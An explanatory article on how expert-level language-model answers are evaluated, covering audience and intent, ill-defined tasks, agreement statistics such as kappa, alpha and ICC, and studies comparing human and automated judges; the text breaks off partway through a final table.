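# Evaluating Expert-Level Generated Responses: Audience, Intent, Ill-Defined Tasks and the Limits of Human Grading

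## What is judged, by whom, and how agreement is measured

In expert evaluation of generated text, specialists, or software that stands in for them, decide how good a language model's answer is. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, and current ones write literature reviews, treatment advice, legal memoranda and business plans that run to many pages. A *deep-expertise response* is a long answer or document of this kind that takes specialist knowledge to judge. The *judge* is whoever scores it, either a person (a human judge) or another language model (an automated judge). In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over those years, while the share with automated judges rose from under 1% before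 2023 to 46%.

A hospital pharmacist, a doctoral student and an investor could all send the same request, "Summarise recent work on mRNA delivery", and need different answers. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions from which a cell builds a protein. It breaks down quickly and does not enter cells easily by itself, so vaccines and drugs based on it need a carrier, usually a tiny particle of fat. The pharmacist wants to know about storage and side effects, and whether the hospital should change how it handles the products. The student wants to know which carriers reach organs other than the liver and how solid the experiments are. The investor wants to know who owns which carrier and how far the trials have got.

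The *asker* is the person whose need led to the task. The *context* is everything about the audience, purpose and constraints that determines what a good response is.

### From the request to the score

Information is first lost when the task is written. The pharmacist knows that she is preparing a page for ward staff, but the task statement leaves this out. The model then usually has to write for a default reader, perhaps a curious generalist, so even a faultless summary may be of little use to anyone who might have asked for it. The summary may also misreport a trial or omit a paper.

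A judge who did not make the request has to imagine a reader, and can catch only the errors they know enough to recognize. The judge then has to turn their view of several pages into a number or a preference, and the study designers' choice between the two matters a good deal. Researchers then average the verdicts over many requests and publish a claim about the model, which can be right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

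By contrast, an answer to "At what temperature must a pharmacy store this vaccine, according to its label?" can be checked against the label. Anyone who can read will reach the same verdict, as will a program that compares two strings of text, no matter who asked or why. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, listed this property first among the marks of a well-structured problem. He asked for "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way of applying it. The mRNA summary has neither. Yang and colleagues made much the same distinction when they chose their papers, leaving out tasks whose output a program can verify by running it or by checking it for exact correctness.

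### Three reasons for a split verdict

Suppose two judges read the same summary, and one gives it 4 out of 4 while the other gives it 2.

They may have had different readers in mind. In that case the task is *underspecified*, meaning that its statement leaves out context the asker could have supplied. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" and warns that verdicts on answers to such queries can be arbitrary. It also reports that widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are full of such queries. In the mRNA case, one message to the asker would be enough to get the missing context.

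The judges may also disagree when both know that the summary is for the student. One thinks a good summary covers the whole field, while the other wants the four results that matter and an argument for choosing them. Such a task is *ill-defined*, meaning that competent people differ about what counts as a good result even when they know the context. Experts often disagree in this way, and asking the student may not help, since the student may have no view.

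Finally, two judges may disagree because one does not know enough. Suppose the summary says that a new particle carries mRNA to the lungs, based on a mouse experiment that two other laboratories have failed to repeat. A specialist in lung delivery will probably notice this at once, whereas a cell biologist sees a fluent paragraph with a citation. The specialist is a *deep-expert*, a judge who works on the exact question and often wrote it. The cell biologist is at best a *near-expert*, who works in the surrounding field. People outside the field know even less. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) give this in *LFQA-E* as their reason for distrusting crowd workers' verdicts on long answers.

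These cases look the same in the scores, with one judge giving a 4 and another a 2, but they need different remedies. More context will not settle a dispute about what a summary should be. A more expert judge could even make matters worse on an underspecified task by having firmer views about what the wrong reader needs. The boundaries between these cases are also unclear. Simon called the boundary between well and ill structured problems "vague, fluid", and someone who has never commissioned a summary may be unable to supply the context until she has seen a draft.

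### Rating, comparing and checking criteria

In an *absolute rating*, the judge sees one response and places it on a scale. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, had three neurosurgeons score 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. The surgeons rated accuracy and four other qualities from 1 to 4, using published evidence and accepted practice because there was no answer key. Rating each response by itself is useful, but judges tend to give most responses scores near one end of the scale. In this study, 207 of the 270 accuracy ratings were the top score, which makes it hard to tell the chatbots apart.

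In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts read three reports on a computer science question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers then broke each ranking into three pairs. Choosing is easier than scoring when there is no single correct answer. But a preference doesn't show whether the better response is good, since the pharmacist may prefer one of two summaries and still use neither.

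A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, often weighted, and the score reflects how many of them the response meets. One criterion for the pharmacist's summary might be that it gives the storage temperature of every approved product. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, includes a rubric-based measure of the fraction of necessary points, or "ingredients", that a report covers. Splitting a large judgement into many small ones shifts much of the difficulty to whoever writes the rubric, who has to know both the field and the asker.

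### Measuring agreement

Since there is no independent measure of how good a long response is, researchers check whether judges agree. *Agreement* is how often judges give the same verdict. *Reliability* is how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses rather than between judges. Neither shows that the judges are right, because judges who overlook the same flaws can still agree.

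Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges gave the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it depends on choices that readers seldom notice. Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement among their experts, counting cases where one expert declared a tie and the other named a winner as disagreements. They say that giving these cases half credit raises the figure to 82.9%. Half credit alone cannot produce that figure, since half a point for every remaining pair would raise 55.0% only to 77.5%. Full credit would be consistent with 82.9%, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners on about one pair in six.

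Agreement also depends on the material being judged. When the same researchers kept only the systems that experts had ranked first and last, agreement rose to 73.1%, but it was 55.3% when they kept the top two. A difference in agreement between two studies is therefore weak evidence that one had better judges.

Luck is a further problem. Two judges who approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a line. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

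κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each judge gave verdicts at random but in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the following invented example, two judges each mark the same 100 mRNA summaries as acceptable or unacceptable.

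| | Judge B: acceptable | Judge B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: acceptable** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Judge A: unacceptable** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The judges agree on 92 summaries, so Po is 0.92. Each accepts 94% of the summaries, which makes Pe 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is then 0.033 / 0.113, roughly 0.29. It is this low because chance alone would produce nearly 89% agreement, and the judges exceeded that by about three points. The table shows that they agreed on two of the ten summaries that at least one of them rejected. If the 92 agreements had split evenly, with 46 acceptable and 46 unacceptable, and the eight disagreements had also split evenly, Pe would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

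Statisticians call it a paradox when agreement is high but kappa is low. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give several examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. With 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70 in a balanced table but 0.32 in a lopsided one. In a still more lopsided table, agreement is 90% and kappa is −0.05. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat this as a defect and recommend another measure, Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which is 0.82 for the lopsided table with 85% agreement. But the low kappa still seems informative for evaluating expert work. The invented judges saw very few bad summaries, so they had little chance to show whether they can find one. Printing the whole table prevents most misreadings, but few papers do so.

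Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea more widely. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing verdicts, and on an ordered scale it can count a 3 and a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 4. For the table above, alpha is also 0.29.

Raw agreement and alpha can differ greatly in real data. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated judges give the same verdict on the same answer in six languages. On the safety of answers in areas such as regulated advice, Command-A's verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because one label dominated. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched 80.04% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. The percentages alone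 would wrongly suggest that Command-A was the more dependable judge.

For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the common form it is the variation between responses divided by the total variation, which also includes differences in strictness between judges and unexplained noise. In the study by Kara and Işık the ICC for accuracy was 0.25 for a single surgeon, so about a quarter of the variation in one surgeon's scores reflected the answers. Averaging helps, and by a predictable amount. If one judge has reliability r, the mean of k judges has reliability

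kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three surgeons this gives 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.50, which matches the value the paper reports. For relevance the figures were 0.15 and 0.35. Larger panels are more reliable. In *Better Together* (2019), where raters scored intelligence reports on a rubric, the ICC rose from 0.498 for the average of two raters to 0.897 for the average of fifteen, but few projects can get that much expert time.

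Like kappa, the ICC tends to be low when nearly every response gets the same score, which may account for part of the surgeons' 0.25. Averaging scores cancels only the errors that judges do not share. The pharmacist's 4 and the investor's 1 differ because the two readers want different things, so the mean represents neither opinion.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that the rankings disagree on two pairs, and 0.67 means that they disagree on six.

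### Single responses and whole systems

Researchers use these statistics in *meta-evaluation*, which tests an evaluation method by comparing its results with human judgments. At the *instance level*, they compare the two for each response. At the *system level*, they average each model's scores over many requests and then compare the averages. This leaves one pair of averages per model, however many texts were judged. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), two judges count errors in the output of 14 models, so the system-level correlation is calculated from only 14 pairs.

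An evaluation method can rank systems accurately even if it often misjudges individual responses, because random errors cancel over many comparisons. For example, if model A's summaries are better than model B's on every request, a judge who picks the better summary only 60% of the time, with independent errors, still has about a 97% chance of preferring model A in a majority of 100 comparisons.

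In the study by Hwang and colleagues, tau-b between the benchmark's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 for systems and 0.25 for single reports. For only the pairs on which the experts agreed with each other, the values were 0.60 and 0.36. A hospital choosing which model to license could make some use of the system figure, but that figure does little to help the pharmacist, who needs to know whether the one summary on her screen is sound.

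When a judge's errors all lean the same way, collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong answer look more certain. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five automated judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous responses. Every judge agreed poorly with the human votes on single comparisons (median kappa = 0.22), partly because the judges could declare ties while the researchers had excluded tied human votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a kappa of 0.30, still ranked nine systems much as people did (tau = 0.89). GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order (tau = 0.17). With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reproduced the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs where people had a clear one. Luna failed on 16 of those 23 pairs at every sample size tested, up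 to 100 verdicts per pair.

The study is small and used lay votes on everyday requests, so its numbers may not transfer to expert work. Still, it is evidence against the common assumption that rankings come out right even when individual verdicts are poor. Hwang and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale with one product, Elicit, which their benchmark ranked second of six and their experts ranked fifth. Without Elicit, the system-level tau-b rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers suspect that this was partly because they had reformatted Elicit's reports, which would mean the experts were marking down a layout that Elicit's users never see.

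## How an unstated audience and purpose change the verdict

Programs that summarise documents are decades older than chatbots, and their developers soon faced the problem of an unstated audience and purpose. In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Spärck Jones (1998), a language-processing researcher at Cambridge, argued that there was no reason to expect one summary to suit every reader and every use, even moderately well. She called the general-purpose summary a will-o'-the-wisp and complained that developers often just tried whatever method they had to hand and waited to see if users would accept the results.

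### Situation, audience and use

Spärck Jones thought that a summary depends above all on its purpose, which she divided into three "purpose factors". The *situation* covers who will use the summary, what for and when. She called it "tied" if the writer knows this in advance, as when a marketing department wants product summaries for one sales drive, and "floating" if not. The *audience* is the class of reader, including what they already know and how well they read the language. She warned against assuming that they resemble the readers of the original text. The *use* is what the summary does for them. It may help them find the original, prepare them to read it, replace it, or remind them of what they once read.

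The pharmacist's situation is tied, her audience is the ward staff, and her page has to replace trial papers they will never open, so it needs to give the findings. If the student only wants to choose which papers to read, a line on the topic of each may be enough.

Spärck Jones wrote, "It is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". Her example is a service that sends public librarians short summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. An easy test is whether each summary includes the administrative details. A better one is whether librarians can reach a decision from it. The test she considered proper is whether they reach the same decision as they would from the full review. She admitted that this would need careful sampling and perhaps a large study, since price and other factors also affect what libraries buy.

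Spärck Jones (2007), in a review also titled *Automatic summarising*, argued that tests which check a summary against its source, or grade its writing, usually assume a purpose without stating it. To check a summary against its source, someone has to decide which points in the source are important. Well-formed prose matters only if the use calls for it, since a table or a list of phrases may serve some readers just as well.

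This seems right about selection and presentation, but less so about errors. A misreported trial is a fault for the pharmacist, the student and the investor alike, and a judge can mark it down without knowing which of them asked. Spärck Jones also noted that purpose usually leaves some choices about the output open.

### A judge who has to guess

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, put the mechanism into symbols. In their model a response y has no value by itself. It has a value U(c, y) in a context c. The request x rarely determines c, so a judge who sees only the request has to infer who might have sent it. The judge's verdict is then an average over the possible contexts, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is:

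V(x, y) = Σ P(c | x) × U(c, y)

Suppose there are two possible readers and two answers, and that every judge would give these scores if told who the reader was:

| | Specialist reader | Lay reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical answer** | 9 | 3 |
| **Plain answer** | 5 | 8 |

Let p be the judge's probability that the reader is a specialist. The technical answer has an expected value of 9p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 6p. The plain one has an expected value of 5p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 3p. The technical answer has the higher expected value only if 9p is greater than 5, so p must be above about 56%.

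A judge who guesses there is a 70% chance that the reader is an expert scores the technical answer 7.2 and the plain one 5.9, and picks the technical one. A judge who guesses 40% scores them 5.4 and 6.8, and picks the plain one. The two judges have the same standards and would agree if they knew who the reader was.

A compromise answer might be worth 7 to either reader. A judge who puts the chance that the reader is a specialist between one third and two thirds would rate it above both other answers, even though the specialist would prefer the technical answer and the lay reader the plain one. Evaluation without context can therefore favour answers written for no particular reader, and a developer who trains a model on such verdicts will get more of these answers.

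Pitis and colleagues also derived an upper limit on a judge's error about the difference between two responses. The limit is the judge's error about how much better one response is for a known reader, plus the error about who the reader is. The second error counts for more when the choice of response matters more to each reader.

Suppose that in the example 40% of the people who send this request are specialists, but the judge guesses 70%. The plain answer is ahead by 1.4 points on average, but the judge puts the technical one ahead by 1.3. The judge has all four scores right, so the whole 2.7-point error comes from the guess about the reader. Better knowledge of the subject reduces only the first term.

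Pitis and colleagues assumed that people judge by averaging across possible readers, but did not test this. Some judges probably picture one likely reader and ignore the rest, in which case the switch in the example comes at 50%. Either way, guesses about the reader can split a panel.

The researchers also built more than 20,000 cases in which the context fully determines which response is better. For example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better draft for a nutrition class gives facts about vitamins and history, while the better one for a business competition discusses sales. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generated the cases, and in samples of 100, human checkers agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time. Because the researchers designed the preference to reverse with context in every case, the dataset provides little evidence of how often this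 happens with ordinary requests.

### Putting the missing context back

*Contextualized Evaluations* addresses that question with 3,580 real queries sampled from five benchmarks and labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model classified 76% as open-ended, meaning that they allow several different detailed answers. The paper's example is "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" The model also labelled 19% as subjective, 18% as incomplete and 2% as ambiguous, and a query could have more than one label.

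The 76% probably overstates the problem, because an open-ended question can have an answer that suits most of the people who ask it. The next step gave a stricter count. Three models each classified whether a query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 queries, or 53%, did. Only 378 of the 3,580 queries came from the two benchmarks of specialist and research questions, so both figures are weak evidence about requests for expert work.

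The researchers represented context as follow-up questions with answers. For "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", the questions concern the asker's background in biology, the reason for asking and the amount of detail wanted. Language models wrote the questions and a short list of possible answers to each, and kept about nine questions per query. GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers, one per question. In a check of 154 queries, 251 crowdworkers (people recruited online for short paid tasks) judged about 76% of the questions important, 90% of the answer lists realistic and 75% complete. The chosen answers still describe an invented asker, whereas real askers know their own answers and may care about something that is on none of the lists.

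The paper sorts missing context into two groups. The first covers the response's focus, intent, intended audience, level of detail, length, format and style, whether it needs references, and which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. The second covers the asker's expertise, profession, interests, age, location, language fluency, cultural background, political views and gender.

The taxonomy includes Spärck Jones's audience and use under other names, but mostly leaves out what she calls situation. The pharmacist might want to say that the ward already has a storage protocol, that the page is due on Friday and that a wrong temperature would mean throwing away stock. The researchers do not claim that the taxonomy is complete, but these gaps seem serious for professional work.

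### What context did to agreement

Judges compared three pairs of models in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, so they read the same default answers with a particular asker in mind. In the third, the models also received the context and wrote new answers for that asker. Three crowdworkers judged each of 100 queries for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five automated judges per pair judged all 1,881 queries in the same settings.

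Agreement among human judges rose with context in all three comparisons. For GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash, it rose from 71% with no context to 75% when only the judges saw the context and 76% when the models saw it too. The corresponding figures were 66%, 71% and 75% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet against Llama-3.1-405B, and 71%, 74% and 74% for Gemma-2-27B against Jamba-1.5-Large. Of these increases, only the one from 66% to 75% was statistically significant. Agreement among the automated judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and all of those gains were significant.

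These percentages overstate how much the judges agreed. Each query's score is the share of judges who gave the majority verdict, so a two-to-one split scores 67%. Three judges choosing between two responses by coin toss would average 75%. Ties lower that chance level, and if 15% of the votes were ties, guessing would give about 66%, which is what the crowdworkers achieved on Claude and Llama without context.

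The published figures for that pair also imply that the judges were unanimous on 18 in 100 queries without context, and on 34 in 100 when both the models and the judges had it. That is an improvement, but the judges were still divided on about two queries in three. In cases where one response met more of the asker's stated requirements than the other, human agreement was between 77% and 83%, but these cases are easier to judge, as are comparisons between the best system and the worst.

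### When the winner changed

The best-known claim in *Contextualized Evaluations* is that context can reverse the ranking of two models. The table gives the percentage of queries each model in a pair won, with the first-named model first. The remaining queries were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Only judges see it | Models and judges see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash | Human | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
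| | Automated | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B | Human | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | Automated | 47.4–47.1 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Jamba-1.5-Large | Human | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | Automated | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the judges saw the context, people kept the same favourite in all three pairs. The main change was that ties between Claude and Llama rose from 4% to 18%. The human winner changed in two pairs, but only after the models had rewritten their answers for the asker, so the judges were comparing different texts. The reversal may mean that GPT-4o is better than Gemini-1.5-Flash at following nine instructions, which would not show that context changes the verdict on a given response.

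The human samples are also small. With no context, Gemini-1.5-Flash won 40 queries and GPT-4o won 33. Chance could easily produce that gap, so it is unclear whether adding context reversed a real ranking.

When given context, the automated judges changed their favourite in all three pairs even though the answers were the same, but Claude and Llama had been almost tied without it. The judges began agreeing with the human majority on one pair and stopped agreeing with it on the other two.

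The automated judges' instructions may explain part of this. Without context, the judges only had to choose the better response. With context, they had to check every follow-up answer and choose the response that incorporated more of them. A judge that counts nine requirements will nearly always find a difference, and the automated judges' ties fell from 6–8% to less than 1%. With context, the crowdworkers also had to mark each requirement before giving an overall preference. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing who is asking from the effect of using a checklist.

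The same problem affects the finding about judges' reasons for their choices. GPT-4o sorted their explanations into surface reasons, such as style, tone and length, and content reasons, such as correctness and relevance. Surface reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when judges had context. But fit with the context counted as a content reason, and judges who have just checked nine requirements are likely to mention them. Some of those requirements concern length or format, so part of the drop may only reflect surface reasons being counted as content reasons.

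Applying these results to expert work calls for further caution because the human judges were crowdworkers, who had about seven minutes per example and could skip unfamiliar topics. The models also all date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, which may be better at asking for or inferring context.

### The reader a default answer assumes

A model given no information about the asker also has to guess. To find out which readers its guess suits, the researchers collected GPT-4o's default answers and had Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each would be to different possible readers. For expertise, these readers ranged from complete beginners to experts.

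The default answers suited people with a basic understanding better than they suited experts, and their language lacked technical depth. They also seemed to suit Western readers, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults better than others.

No person checked the result about expertise. The researchers compared human and automated ratings for three other attributes, using 25 queries for each, and found correlations of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The result is still plausible and would matter for expert evaluation. If models write for a reader with basic knowledge and judges picture the same reader, the answers will score well even though experts find them thin.

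Telling the model who is asking may not fully correct this. When the researchers gave GPT-4o details about the asker, the relevance of its answers still varied between kinds of asker, particularly with how much detail they wanted. Gemini-1.5-Pro was again the only judge.

### Professional profiles and fixed goals

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a later study of health and financial advice, relied more on professionals. It recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported working in healthcare or financial advice to write profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income and debt, and also be isolated or chronically ill. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions that gave no personal details. OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7,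 once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For the least vulnerable users, scores stayed at 5 or rose to 6. When given no user profile, the judge seems to have scored the answers as if the user were fairly fortunate.

The design is cleaner than the one in *Contextualized Evaluations*, because the responses stayed the same and the judge's instructions hardly changed. Its weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check the automated judge's scores against those of professionals, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the gap. In the earlier experiment, context also changed automated judges' verdicts more than people's, so scores from doctors or financial advisers might drop less.

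A second experiment put one, three or five personal facts into the question itself. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from about 3 to nearly 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. Using the facts professionals considered most relevant, rather than those ordinary users said they would mention, made little difference because the two lists largely overlapped. Adding context to a task therefore helps, but a judge may need to know more about the asker than the asker would think to mention.

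Automated judges do not always use what they are told. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that explaining a user's request to automated safety judges helped consistently on one set of prompts and had no significant effect on another. In an earlier, more extreme case, Pitis and colleagues told judges that the aim was to collect bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. GPT-4 Turbo still chose the originally preferred response in 39% of pairs from one dataset and 31% from another. For a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 70% and 87%.

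People can agree closely when a study fixes the goal for them. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) wrote 230 scenarios in which someone asks for advice with a definite goal. In one, a person who has lost a job and has two months of savings wants to know what to do first, so warm reassurance alone fails. In others the person wants comfort, and a list of practical steps would fail. Two outside raters, recruited online, scored how well 191 responses advanced the goal. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.89. The raters had a detailed scoring guide and there was no comparison group without the goal, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the goal. Reading the goal from a scenario is also easier than judging a specialist's report.

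Experts do much worse when they have to infer the goal. In *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a panel of experts rated how human-like chatbot replies were and was unanimous on only about half of them. The researchers traced some disagreements to different readings of the user's intent or mood, and others to different tastes in length and tone or different views on whether to offer advice at all. For example, one expert might find a brief reply cold while another thought it suitably restrained.

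## What the person who asked knows that other judges do not

*Original intent* is what the asker wanted the response to do for them, including the gap in their knowledge or work it was meant to fill. Anyone who didn't write the message has to infer that intent from the wording, as the experts in the *GrowLoop* study did.

Suppose the student who asks about mRNA delivery has already read the main reviews and is stuck on why other laboratories cannot repeat a promising lung experiment. She would see at once that a summary repeating those reviews is useless to her, but a colleague who knows the field equally well might call it excellent. Telling the colleague that the reader is a doctoral student who wants detail would help a little, but he still would not know what she has already read.

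### Putting the intent in writing

Researchers who test search engines have dealt with this problem for decades. Since 1992, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has set search topics for competing systems and had judges mark which retrieved documents are relevant. A traditional TREC topic has a title of a few words, a description of the need in about a sentence, and a narrative that records the original intent by explaining which documents count as relevant and which don't.

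A few extra words can change what a query appears to ask for. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) lists topics from a similar Japanese-run evaluation. One is titled "Tokyo olympics coronavirus athlete", which might come from someone looking for athletes who caught the virus. According to its description, the asker wanted to know which athletes had voiced concerns about holding the Games during the pandemic.

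Many newer test collections take their queries from search logs, so nobody who judges the results knows what the searcher wanted. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), two new judges per topic re-judged one such collection, from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track. They agreed poorly with the other judges, although the ranking of systems stayed stable. The researchers also scored the human judges as if they were search systems, where a score of 1 means the first ten results are in perfect order according to the official judgments. They put a reasonable upper bound at about 0.81 because the queries are ambiguous. The best systems had already reached the human level, and a system that scores much higher may just have learned the official judges' guesses.

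### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, sorted judges into three classes. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task who wrote the topic, "silver" judges were experts who did not write it, and "bronze" judges did not write it and were not experts. Comparing gold with silver comes close to isolating the effect of knowing the original intent, since both groups are experts. Comparing silver with bronze shows what expertise adds.

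Agreement between the three groups was low. Replacing one group's judgments with another's changed the systems' scores and rankings only slightly, but the changes were consistent, so adding more topics would not necessarily remove them. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace the other two groups and that gold judges are preferable.

However, Ellen Voorhees, a TREC researcher, concluded in 2000 that using the topic's author as the judge did not substantially change how systems compared. The two results are compatible if the choice of judge matters mainly when systems are close in quality.

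Some of what the asker or an expert knows can also be passed on to other judges. Sakai and colleagues describe a 2008 study of programming and biomedical searches, which found that generalists' judgments were shallow and inaccurate but improved when experts wrote them an explanation of what the query meant. However, those experts had not made the searches and were themselves interpreting the wording.

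### Searchers who judged their own searches

*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013), a Google study, is the largest direct test of original intent. Paid assessors picked queries they had made for personal reasons from their own search history, yielding 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. Each query went to its owner and five other assessors, who compared two sets of ten results side by side and chose the set they would prefer if they were the person searching, or declared no preference. The interface did not show owners which queries were theirs.

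In five of the six experiments, the researchers knew which set was better on average because they had made the other one worse. They assumed that, over many queries, Google's ordering beats any reshuffling of it. Each assessor's choice scored +1 for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. The table shows how many assessors it would take to establish, at the usual 95% level, that the better set was better.

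| Better set | Worse set | Owners needed | Non-owners needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results 1 and 12–20 | Results 1 and 42–50 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| Top ten | Top ten with two higher and two lower results swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| Top ten | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| Results 1 and 12–20 | The same, with result 21 inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
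| Top ten | Top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

Owners had the higher average score in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in the first, second and last rows. The last row tested dropping a word from a query, which often changes the query's meaning. Non-owners chose the worse set more often than owners did in that experiment, while in the first row they mostly declared no preference more often.

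Small differences in score can produce large savings because the number of assessors needed is roughly

n = C² / m²

where m is the average score and C depends on how much the scores vary and how much confidence the researchers want. Take C = 1 for simplicity. If non-owners average 0.05 and owners 0.09, the test needs 400 non-owners or about 123 owners. If they average 0.30 and 0.34, it needs about 11 or 9. The asker's knowledge is therefore worth most when the two things being compared are nearly equal, which is also when evaluators most need help.

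Memory may explain part of the owners' advantage. The two largest savings came from experiments in which the better set was Google's actual top ten, which the owners might have seen when they first searched. Chouldechova and Mease designed the experiment in the first row to avoid this. Owners still did significantly better, but the saving was only half as large.

In the sixth experiment, Chouldechova and Mease tested a real change that Google was considering. Ordinary assessors had disliked it, while data from live users looked neutral. The owners' verdicts were also neutral, which suggests that the assessors had misjudged what searchers wanted. The researchers admit that they cannot make this case convincingly without revealing the change.

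Using query owners as judges is also difficult in practice. A search company cannot track down the people who wrote the queries in its logs, and volunteers drop out of long studies. Volunteers also choose which queries to share, and the donated queries had about half as many spelling errors as ordinary ones.

### Experts who question language models

In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to long answers from language models. They recruited people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in a field, and asked each for five difficult questions they had met at work or were curious about. One question was what an architect should consider when reusing the foundation of a demolished building. The dataset has 2,177 questions in 32 fields. Of the 524 people who wrote questions, 92% judged an answer to at least one of their own, which fits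 the figure of 484 experts in the paper's abstract.

The experts rated the usefulness of each answer to their own questions, then judged whether each claim in it was relevant, correct and supported by the cited source. They rewrote claims that fell short. The systems date from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The experts found 87–89% of GPT-4's answers useful when it wrote them without searching, compared with 73–80% for systems that searched first. But the web pages that GPT-4 cited from memory were usually unrelated to the claims. Across all systems, the experts marked only slightly more than half of the claims as definitely correct.

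The asker is the natural judge of whether an answer is useful. But if a structural engineer asks about a foundation, another structural engineer could check the answer's claims equally well or better. *EXPERTQA* had the same person judge usefulness and check the claims.

The study doesn't show how far askers differ from other judges, because no other expert judged the same answers independently. The researchers checked a sample of 60 questions in each of two fields they knew, and agreed with more than 85% of the experts' verdicts on most of the qualities. But they could see each verdict when they marked whether they agreed with it, which probably raised the figure.

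### Near-experts, deep-experts and the automated judge

Hwang and colleagues compared three ways of matching questions with five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. In the random setting, the researchers assigned questions without regard to specialty. In the near-expert setting, the four computer scientists picked questions close to their own expertise. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

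The automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each report on its coverage of necessary points, the relevance of its paragraphs and two aspects of its citations. The researchers compared the average of these scores with the experts' preferences.

| | Random | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Real user queries | Real user queries | Written by the judge |
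| Questions | 200 | 20 | 25 |
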